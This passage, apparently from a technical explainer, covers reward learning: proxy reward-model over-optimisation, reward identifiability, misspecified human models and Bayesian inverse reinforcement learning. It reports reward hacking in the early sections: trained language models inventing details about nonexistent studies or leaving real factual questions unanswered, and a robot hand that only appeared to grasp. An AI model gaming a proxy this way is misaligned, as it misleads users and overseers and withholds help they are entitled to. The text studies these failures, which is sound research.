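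They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. This moves the model's output by a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: gold = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold = d × (a − b × ln d)

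Here a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, and a and b changed smoothly with proxy size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. A larger language model gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Like ending the training early, the KL penalty limited how far the model moved but did not raise the gold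 score at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but a gold score of −0.34.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. If an answer's proxy score is 2 points above average, its expected gold score is then 1 point above average, and noise accounts for the other point. Selecting harder still improves the answers, but the gold score rises only half as fast as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to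 get worse among the answers that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the model moves away from the kind of answers in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later work shows that the decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the true reward.

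*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gold score mostly levelled off. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models with a KL penalty against reward models built from the same two families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, but the gold score had fallen by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers attribute the small decline to the KL penalty, which fits the earlier finding that the penalty works like stopping early. In a single run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell further than in runs with stronger ones.

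Behaviour can change greatly even when the average stays flat. Neither proxy gave higher scores to correct facts, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail and the Llama proxy to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

| Model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
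|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen trained with the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen trained with the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama trained with the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Llama trained with the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

The Llama proxy therefore reduced fabrication, but at the cost of models that often would not answer questions about real things.

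How far a developer can safely optimise depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. The best of N random answers is then about √(2 × ln N) standard deviations above average. A divergence of K allows roughly a choice among exp(K) answers, while M comparisons give information about at most 2M. The possible gain, in standard deviations, is therefore at most

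√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the reference cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises it only slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold score depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The score grew roughly as √(ln M), which fitted far better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of stored answers, so it is still open whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

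Another way to limit over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons on the trained model's answers and repeat the process, as Christiano and colleagues did with their clips. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, especially when each new reward model trained on comparisons from all rounds so far. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Other remedies estimate where the reward model is uncertain, for instance by training several reward models and checking where they disagree.

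### What a gold reward can show about people

A gold model can score thousands of answers at every stage of training, so these experiments show in detail how a proxy diverges from the gold model that labelled its data, but not how far the gold model is from what people want. In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point out that human labellers can also pick answers that only appear to match what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

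The gold model and the proxies may also make the same mistakes, which would hide some of the over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues checked their gold score against judges from an unrelated model family, and the judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

People are also less consistent than a gold model. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from two methods, the raters agreed with one another 65% of the time if both methods were good and 87% of the time if one was clearly worse. Gao and colleagues' gold model always picked the answer it scored higher. Aouad and colleagues did test noisy labels, reversing about a third of them at random, and the growth with M kept the same shape. But random errors average out with more data, while a bias that most people share, such as a preference for confident answers, does not.

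### Other behaviour as a choice

Comparisons are only one kind of evidence about a reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* models many kinds of human behaviour as Boltzmann choices from a set of options. To learn about the reward from a behaviour this way, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Signal | The person's options | What each option stands for |
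|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Correction by pushing the robot | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Stop command | Pressing stop or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or completing the planned path |

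In the vase gridworld, suppose the robot plans to drive through the vase and the owner presses stop before it moves. Staying put returns 0. Carrying on returns −0.9 if the owner values the vase at 8 points and 7.1 if the owner doesn't care about it. With β = 1, an owner who cares has a 71% chance of pressing stop, and one who doesn't has a 0.08% chance. A robot that started at 50% should now be 99.9% sure that the owner cares. Watching the owner take the detour raised that probability only to 96%.

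Every signal gives a probability for each candidate reward, so a robot can combine several signals by multiplying these probabilities, as long as the signals are independent given the reward. In the paper's simulations, demonstrations were the most informative signal at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for settling details. The choice of signal can also be evidence, since an owner who presses stop has chosen not to push the robot in a better direction.

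In a comparison, the person is shown the options, but for the other signals the designer has to guess which options the person was choosing between, and a wrong guess can mislead the robot. If the owner pressed stop because a child had walked into the room, the press carried no information about the vase, but the robot would still calculate 99.9%.

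## What the data cannot settle about the reward

The robot that misread the stop button was 99.9% sure of something false. If the owner had pressed the button ten more times because of the child, the robot would have become even more certain. More data closes only one of the three gaps that can separate an inferred reward from the true one:

- Too little data: the robot has seen the owner choose a route once, and chance may have played a part. Further observations help.
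- Ambiguity: several rewards would lead the owner to behave in exactly the same way, so no amount of this behaviour can tell them apart.
- A wrong model of the person: the robot assumes a false link between the owner's reward and the owner's behaviour, so it can become certain of the wrong reward.

A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it down to a set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same. If every change that leaves the data the same also preserves the best policy, a designer who only wants that policy doesn't need to know which reward in the set is true.

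### What unlimited data leaves open

Most of the ambiguity comes from four kinds of change:

- Constant shift: add the same number to the reward for every step.
- Positive scaling: multiply every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping: add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move.
- Redistribution over next states: if an action can lead to several states, raise the reward for reaching some of them and lower it for others, so that the action's average reward stays the same. Steps that never happen can have any reward at all.

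Adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential in every state, and it is harmless only if runs never end. In the vase gridworld, a run ends at the charger. If we add 3 points to every move, each move earns 2 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving around forever is then worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 points, while the short route to the charger is worth 12.8.

| Unlimited data | Changes that the data cannot reveal |
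|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | All four, and any other change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann choices of actions, with β known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole paths, with β known | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for steps that no path reaches |
| Boltzmann comparisons of path fragments of any length, with β known | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
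| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | Positive scaling, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, other changes that keep the order |

If β is unknown, positive scaling joins the list for Boltzmann choosers too.

People's choices reveal more about their rewards when they sometimes make mistakes. An owner who always takes the best route takes the detour whether the vase is worth 4 points or 400. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 68% of the time if the vase is worth 4 points and 99% of the time if it is worth 8, so the frequency of mistakes indicates how much the owner values the vase. Similarly, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of someone's preferences. Someone who ranks three outcomes might value them at 1, 2 and 10 or at 1, 9 and 10. They would prefer an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes to a guaranteed middle outcome only in the first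 case. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information from mistakes depends heavily on people making them in exactly the way the Boltzmann rule describes.

As long as the environment stays the same, most of this ambiguity doesn't prevent us from finding an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they reveal only the order of outcomes. In a random environment, each action can lead to several outcomes, and their order alone doesn't determine which action is best.

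### When the environment changes

Redistribution becomes dangerous when the learned reward is used somewhere else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot on a slippery floor. If it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way, and the floor wraps around at the edges. The following two rewards fit their example:

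| Move that the robot actually makes | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under reward B. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0 under both. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under A as under B, so nobody could tell from a person's policy on this floor which reward the person has. Once the floor dries, the robot always moves straight, and the best policy is to go right in every square under A but left under B.

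The change in the floor doesn't have to be this large. Suppose an action leads to one of two squares with equal probability. Adding 1,000 points to the reward for the first square and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second doesn't change the action's expected value. If the chance of reaching the first square rises to 51%, the same adjustment adds 20 points to that value, and a larger adjustment would add more.

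The discount factor raises the same problem. Suppose a person with a γ of 0.9 can reach a goal directly or by way of a halfway point. Adding 900 points for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 1,000 for going on from there to the goal leaves the value of the indirect route unchanged, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. For an agent with a γ of 0.91, the same changes make the indirect route 10 points worse.

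Skalse and Abate proved that these failures are general. Their result covers optimal behaviour, Boltzmann choices and the form of maximum entropy IRL that works one action at a time. Some rewards that fit the data perfectly rank policies in opposite orders in a new setting if its transition probabilities differ at all from those in the training environment. The same happens if the discount factor differs, provided the agent's actions affect what happens. A new starting state does not cause this problem, as long as the data cover every state.

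This limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't mean learned rewards usually fail when conditions change slightly. The counterexamples for small changes need large rewards that almost cancel, and a learner biased toward small or sparse rewards would not tend to select them. That bias helps only if the true reward is also small or sparse. Restricting the form of the reward can also help, as the state-only reward of Fu and colleagues did in the rearranged maze.

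### Watching people in several environments

Observing a person in a second environment rules out rewards that fit their behavior only in the first. An observer who also watched the person on a dry floor would know whether that person had reward A or reward B. If the vase's owner takes the detour even in a room where it loses 10 more points than the short route, the vase must be worth more than 10 points.

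Amin, Jiang and Singh turned this into a learning procedure in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks, and in each one it proposes the policy it thinks the person would choose. If the policy surprises the person by being worse than what they would have done, they demonstrate what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low, so the agent doesn't have to settle differences between rewards that never affect a task.

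Observing agents in two environments is often enough to identify their shared reward up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered two agents that have the same reward and follow the maximum entropy model, but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each agent's behaviour alone fits many rewards, which differ by potential shaping. If the environments differ in a suitable way, the rewards that fit both agents differ only by a constant shift. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that watching experts can never determine this constant.

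According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and others found earlier that several well-chosen environments also identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a shift and a scale. The scale remains undetermined because they don't assume that the amount of randomness in the person's choices is known.

Combining different kinds of data from one environment can also help, as long as each kind reveals something the other misses. For example, exact scores for whole episodes reveal how a reward is divided among next states, which a person's choices of action do not. But Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave much the same ambiguity within a fixed environment, so a designer will often learn more by changing the environment than by collecting a new kind of data in the same one.

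### How far apart two rewards are

Euclidean distance is a misleading measure of how wrong a learned reward is. Each reward can be written as a list of numbers, one for each possible step, and the distance between two rewards is the Euclidean length of the difference between their lists. If a reward R has length 10, then R and 100 × R are 990 apart, although the same behaviour is always best under both. The rewards 0.01 × R and −0.01 × R are only 0.2 apart, yet the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

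Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores shifts, scale and shaping. It first removes the effect of any shaping. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses EPIC as part of a training loss, writes the adjusted reward as

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

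where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Suppose someone adds shaping to r, and let m be the average potential. The four parts of the formula then change by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ²m − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γm and γm − γ²m. These add up to zero, so the adjusted reward stays the same. The distance between two rewards is then √((1 − ρ) / 2), where ρ is the correlation between their adjusted versions. It is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

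Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other. The distance can be computed without training a policy. In their experiments, the distance from a learned reward to the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unseen environments.

The random draws are a weakness because they include impossible steps, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be badly wrong about such steps, since nothing like them appeared in its training data. EPIC also ignores how likely each step is, so it puts rewards A and B the same distance apart on the slippery floor as on the dry one.

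*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances that do depend on the environment. The version that Skalse and Abate use works as follows:

1. Collect all the rewards that differ from the given one only by shaping and redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the distance between the two results.

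The STARC distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The distance between rewards A and B is therefore 0 on the slippery floor and 1 on the dry floor. Geometrically, it measures the angle between two directions, and it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. A small distance is thus evidence that optimising the learned reward is safe, but only in the environment used to compute it.

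### When the model of the person is wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer has a correct model of how the person's behaviour depends on their reward. In practice, nobody has such a model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which mistakes in the model would still lead to the right answer, given unlimited data.

A robot that assumes the Boltzmann rule will still find the optimal policy when the person doesn't follow the rule, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose three buttons are worth 3, 2 and 0 points, and a person presses the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. This person doesn't follow the rule, but a robot that assumes it with β = 1 will press the right button, because it will infer that the best button is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, points more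 than each of the others. But it will also infer that the other two are equally good, so if the best button breaks, it won't know which of them to press.

If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann rule tolerates only a wrong value of β. A robot that assumes β = 1 for a person with β = 2 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which doesn't change the ranking. The maximum entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong setting for how random the person is, and a model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no mistakes.

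None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The 2023 paper suggested that small mistakes would presumably lead to similar policies, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this isn't guaranteed. However small the mistake, the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one can reach at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This matters because estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and many studies find that people don't discount by a fixed factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) concludes that IRL alone can be insufficient to characterise such people's preferences.

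The 2024 paper also proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is safe against small errors in the observed policy. For example, if two options are worth 0.01 and 0 to someone at β = 1, they pick the better one 50.25% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can make the other option look better, so the learned reward ranks the two in the wrong order. Considering only rewards above a certain size doesn't solve this, because shaping can make the rewards larger without making the person's preference stronger.

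In some cases, this result is less serious than it sounds. STARC ignores scale, so the reversal counts as the largest possible error even though the person loses only 0.01 points. The result is more worrying for people who choose unreliably. At β = 0.01, a person who values one option a full point above another also picks it only 50.25% of the time, so a preference that matters to them can be hard to detect from their nearly random choices.

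Experiments show that wrong models also do damage outside worst cases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases in randomly generated environments and a driving task. They compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. Assuming the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves, some of which made the reward easier to infer. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

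Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful. They also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identified assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behavior. Under those assumptions, improving the model lowers the maximum error in the reward. They tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

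Skalse and Abate object that this analysis measures errors by the raw difference between rewards, which can be small even when the rewards lead to opposite behaviour. The analysis also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false because shaping and redistribution produce other rewards that fit equally well. It also relies on a technical condition, and Hong and colleagues do not show that this condition holds in typical cases. These objections weaken the guarantee, but not the practical advice to improve the model of human behaviour, since Chan and colleagues also found that better models led to smaller errors.

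### Separating what people want from how they fail

A natural response is to learn the model of the person from the same behaviour as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. Their argument has five steps:

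1. The most that anyone can learn by watching a person is the person's complete policy.
2. For any reward whatsoever, some planner turns it into that policy. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.
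4. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation of the policy can be.
5. A realistic account of a person's biases is longer, so Occam's razor favours the absurd explanations over the realistic one.

The clearest absurd explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. An owner who values the vase at 8 points and plans perfectly takes the detour, for a return of 3.85. An owner who gains 1 point per move, loses 10 at the charger, gains 8 for a broken vase and always picks the worst plan also takes the detour, because its return is now −3.85, the lowest available. This second explanation adds only two minus signs to the program, one for the reward and one for the planner. A robot that tried to help on the basis of this explanation would break the vase and then drive around forever without reaching the charger, for a return of 18 points under the reversed reward.

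Watching the owner in more rooms can't show whether their reward is R or −R, because a person who always picks the best plan for R behaves exactly like one who always picks the worst plan for −R in every possible environment. Rewards A and B, by contrast, led to different behavior once the floor dried.

Other absurd explanations attribute no real preferences to the person. One pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that produces the person's policy whatever the reward is. Another pairs a planner that looks only one step ahead with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Both are easy to build from the policy.

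Step 5 is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, they ask why anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's behaviour may be orderly because they pursue goals, so the shortest description of the policy may include their real reward and real biases. Even then, a program that calculates the policy this way needs only a few more lines to relabel the result as an absurd explanation, so the realistic account would tie with the absurd ones and Occam's razor wouldn't select it.

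The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Designing a language around the true explanation would require knowing it already.

A stronger objection is that people constantly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, for instance about what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would suffice. On this reading, their result shows that every successful method of inferring rewards contains such an assumption, not that inferring rewards is impossible.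 The Boltzmann rule contains one, because a positive β means that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes the owner who always picks the worst plan.

A strict assumption like the Boltzmann rule gives definite answers, but they may be wrong for people with systematic biases. A looser assumption can accommodate those biases but leaves more rewards possible. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the person's behaviour. They are more doubtful about treating apparent mistakes as the best use of limited brainpower, because this is very hard in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

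Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem either. An answer is also behaviour, and an owner who always picked the worst plan for their reward would give misleading answers. We can reasonably take people at their word, but doing so is a normative assumption. Step 1 covers only behaviour, so it doesn't apply to evidence from inside the brain. But a neuroscientist would still have to decide which signals represent what the person wants and which represent mistakes.

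### Whether there is a true reward to find

The discussion so far has assumed that the person has a true reward, even if nobody can find it. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that puts this in doubt, although they use it to show how complicated judgements about rationality are. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. People from the same culture disagree about which choices in a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also change how people describe their values.

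One could argue from this evidence that there is no true reward, so a method that infers one is measuring something that doesn't exist. The argument is that a true reward would rank outcomes the same way however someone asked about them, but people's rankings depend on irrelevant details, and behaviour alone doesn't show which of their answers is the real one.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. A person might have a stable reward and report it badly, just as a faulty thermometer gives varying readings of a steady temperature. But we can check a thermometer against a better one, and we have no such check for a person's reward. The anchoring experiments make it plausible that in some cases there is no stable reward to report. People changed what they would pay for ordinary goods after writing down the last digits of their social security number. Someone who offers more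 for a bottle of wine after writing a high number may have had no exact price in mind before being asked.

The objection is much weaker where people's judgements are stable. Knox and colleagues could see that a parked car is better than a wrecked one without a complete theory of drivers' values, and reordering survey questions is unlikely to change that judgement. A reward for a narrow task can be correct for everything the task involves, even if the person has no settled view on much else.

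Some goods fall between the clear cases and the unstable ones because a person finds them incomparable. No single reward can represent this, but a set of rewards can, if one outcome counts as better only when every reward in the set ranks it higher. Such a set looks just like the set of rewards consistent with ambiguous data, but it calls for different treatment. Data from another room might settle whether the owner values the vase at 4 points or 400. But if the owner has no settled view on how to trade the vase against a faster charge, more observation won't reveal one, and someone has to decide how the robot should act.

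Some philosophers would define the true reward as the one a person would endorse after careful reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such proposals are underdefined and disputed. A designer who adopts one still has to choose what information the person receives, who argues with them and when the reflection stops, and each choice could lead to a different reward.

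## Computing a probability distribution over rewards

A method that returns a single reward doesn't show how many others fit the evidence. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives each candidate reward a probability, so a robot can distinguish the well-established parts of its owner's reward from the uncertain ones. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) sets out the approach.

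The prior is the probability of each reward R before the robot sees any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability that a person with that reward would act as the robot observed. For an action a in state s, it is the Boltzmann choice rule applied to Q-values:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q\*(s, a′))

Q\* is the action's Q-value under R, so the person in this model may make a mistake now but evaluates each action as if they will make no mistakes afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person's policy stays fixed, so the likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the likelihoods of its actions. Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior.

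Suppose a person picks one action over another three times. Under reward 1 the chosen action is worth 1 point more than its rival, and under reward 2 they are worth the same. With β = 2, someone with reward 1 makes this choice 88% of the time, and someone with reward 2 makes it half the time. If both rewards start at 50%, the probability of reward 1 after the three choices is

0.881³ / (0.881³ + 0.5³) = 0.683 / (0.683 + 0.125) = 0.85

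If the person then picks the rival once, it falls to 57%.

The denominator of the choice rule depends on the reward, so the robot has to calculate it for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior treats it as part of a constant, which would favour any reward that makes every action valuable. Later papers include the denominator explicitly.

### What the prior assumes

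Most of the priors Ramachandran and Amir describe treat each state's reward as independent of the others. They differ in how much probability they assign to large rewards.

| Prior | Assumption | Probability of a reward of 8, relative to a reward of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All rewards within a range are equally likely | 1 |
| Laplace, average size 2 | Most rewards are near zero, but a few may be large | 0.14 |
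| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 | Most rewards are near zero, and large ones are very rare | 0.002 |

The Laplace prior also penalizes rewards concentrated in one state less than the Gaussian prior does. It gives the same probability to rewards of 4 and 0 in two states as to a reward of 2 in each, whereas this Gaussian prior makes the even split 2.7 times as likely. The Laplace prior is therefore better suited to a task with a single goal.

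The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J × Σ R(s)R(s′) − H × Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. A negative J makes neighbours more likely to have rewards of the same sign, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. Ramachandran and Amir tried this prior on adventure games in which the state records facts such as whether a door is locked. Two states that differ in only one such fact are neighbours and often have similar rewards, because a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than uniform or Gaussian priors.

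A more accurate reward estimate does not always produce a better policy. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) drew the reward weights of regions in a gridworld from a Gaussian distribution, then inferred them using either a uniform prior or that same Gaussian. In a 24-by-24 grid with 36 regions, the distance between the posterior's mean weights and the true ones was 3.27 with the uniform prior and 0.86 with the Gaussian prior. But the Gaussian prior improved the resulting policy in only two of the four settings where they compared the priors.

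### The most probable reward

Many of the rules that older methods use to choose among rewards turn out to be priors. Ramachandran and Amir state that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Taking logarithms shows where the prior comes in:

ln P(R | data) = ln P(data | R) − (total size of the rewards) / b + constant

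Here b is the average size of a reward under the Laplace prior. Ng and Russell subtract λ times the total size of the rewards, so their preference for sparse rewards amounts to a belief that most rewards are near zero. A larger λ corresponds to a smaller b.

The match between the other terms is less obvious, and the paper omits the proof. Ng and Russell's margin term rises by one point whenever the gap between the best and second-best actions grows by one point. With two actions and β = 2, the logarithm of the Boltzmann likelihood rises by only 0.002 when the gap grows from 3 to 4, because the probability of the correct choice is already close to 1.

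Choi and Kim get a broader correspondence by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with exp(β × f), where f can be any measure of how well a reward fits the demonstrations. In their scheme, the version of Ng and Russell's method that works from sampled paths has a uniform prior, and its f is the return of the demonstrations minus the best possible return. Maximum entropy IRL also has a uniform prior but uses a different f.

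Choi and Kim also argue for using the most probable reward instead of the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir had recommended the mean because its optimal policy has the highest expected return over the posterior. Their counterexample, from Choi and Kim, is a corridor of five squares, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The best policy always takes the first action, and the demonstrations show this in every square. Yet the optimal policy for the mean reward stays at the left end once it is there, even with a prior centred on the true rewards.

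This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, so the posterior gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrator was wrong, and those rewards affect the mean. The most probable reward reproduces the demonstrations better in this example, but keeping only that reward discards the information about which others remain plausible.

### A planning problem for every candidate

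A reward with many components has too many possible values to list. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, the program proposes a nearby reward. It moves there if the new reward is more probable than the current one, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

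To find that ratio, the program must solve a planning problem to get the Q-values of the proposed reward. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that solving one such problem can take hours when it requires a deep neural network, and the walk involves thousands of these problems.

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by storing the best policy for the current reward. As long as the policy stays the same, the Q-values are a linear function of the reward and take little computation to update. In the vase gridworld, raising the penalty for a broken vase from 2 points to 3 leaves the short route optimal, so the program can keep its plan. Raising it again to 4 crosses the threshold of 3.25, and the program has to plan again, starting from the old policy.

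They also proved that with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided the largest possible reward shrinks as the environment grows. They say this condition is hardly a restriction, because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But if β is fixed, tiny rewards imply that the person chooses almost at random, and if β rises to compensate, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially.

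Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation with a method called ValueWalk. It proposes Q-values and then computes the reward from them using the Bellman equation, much as IQ-Learn does. In the vase gridworld, "right" has a Q-value of 7.1 at the start and leads to a square worth 9, so its reward is 7.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −1, the cost of a move. ValueWalk computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior probability from the reward, with a correction for the change of variables. This requires no planning. The calculation also has a gradient, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant candidates that are still probable.

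Successive steps of a walk resemble each other, so Bajgar and colleagues measured how many seconds it took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. They also ran PolicyWalk with the gradient-based sampler to separate the effects of the two improvements.

| Method | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with the gradient-based sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
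| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

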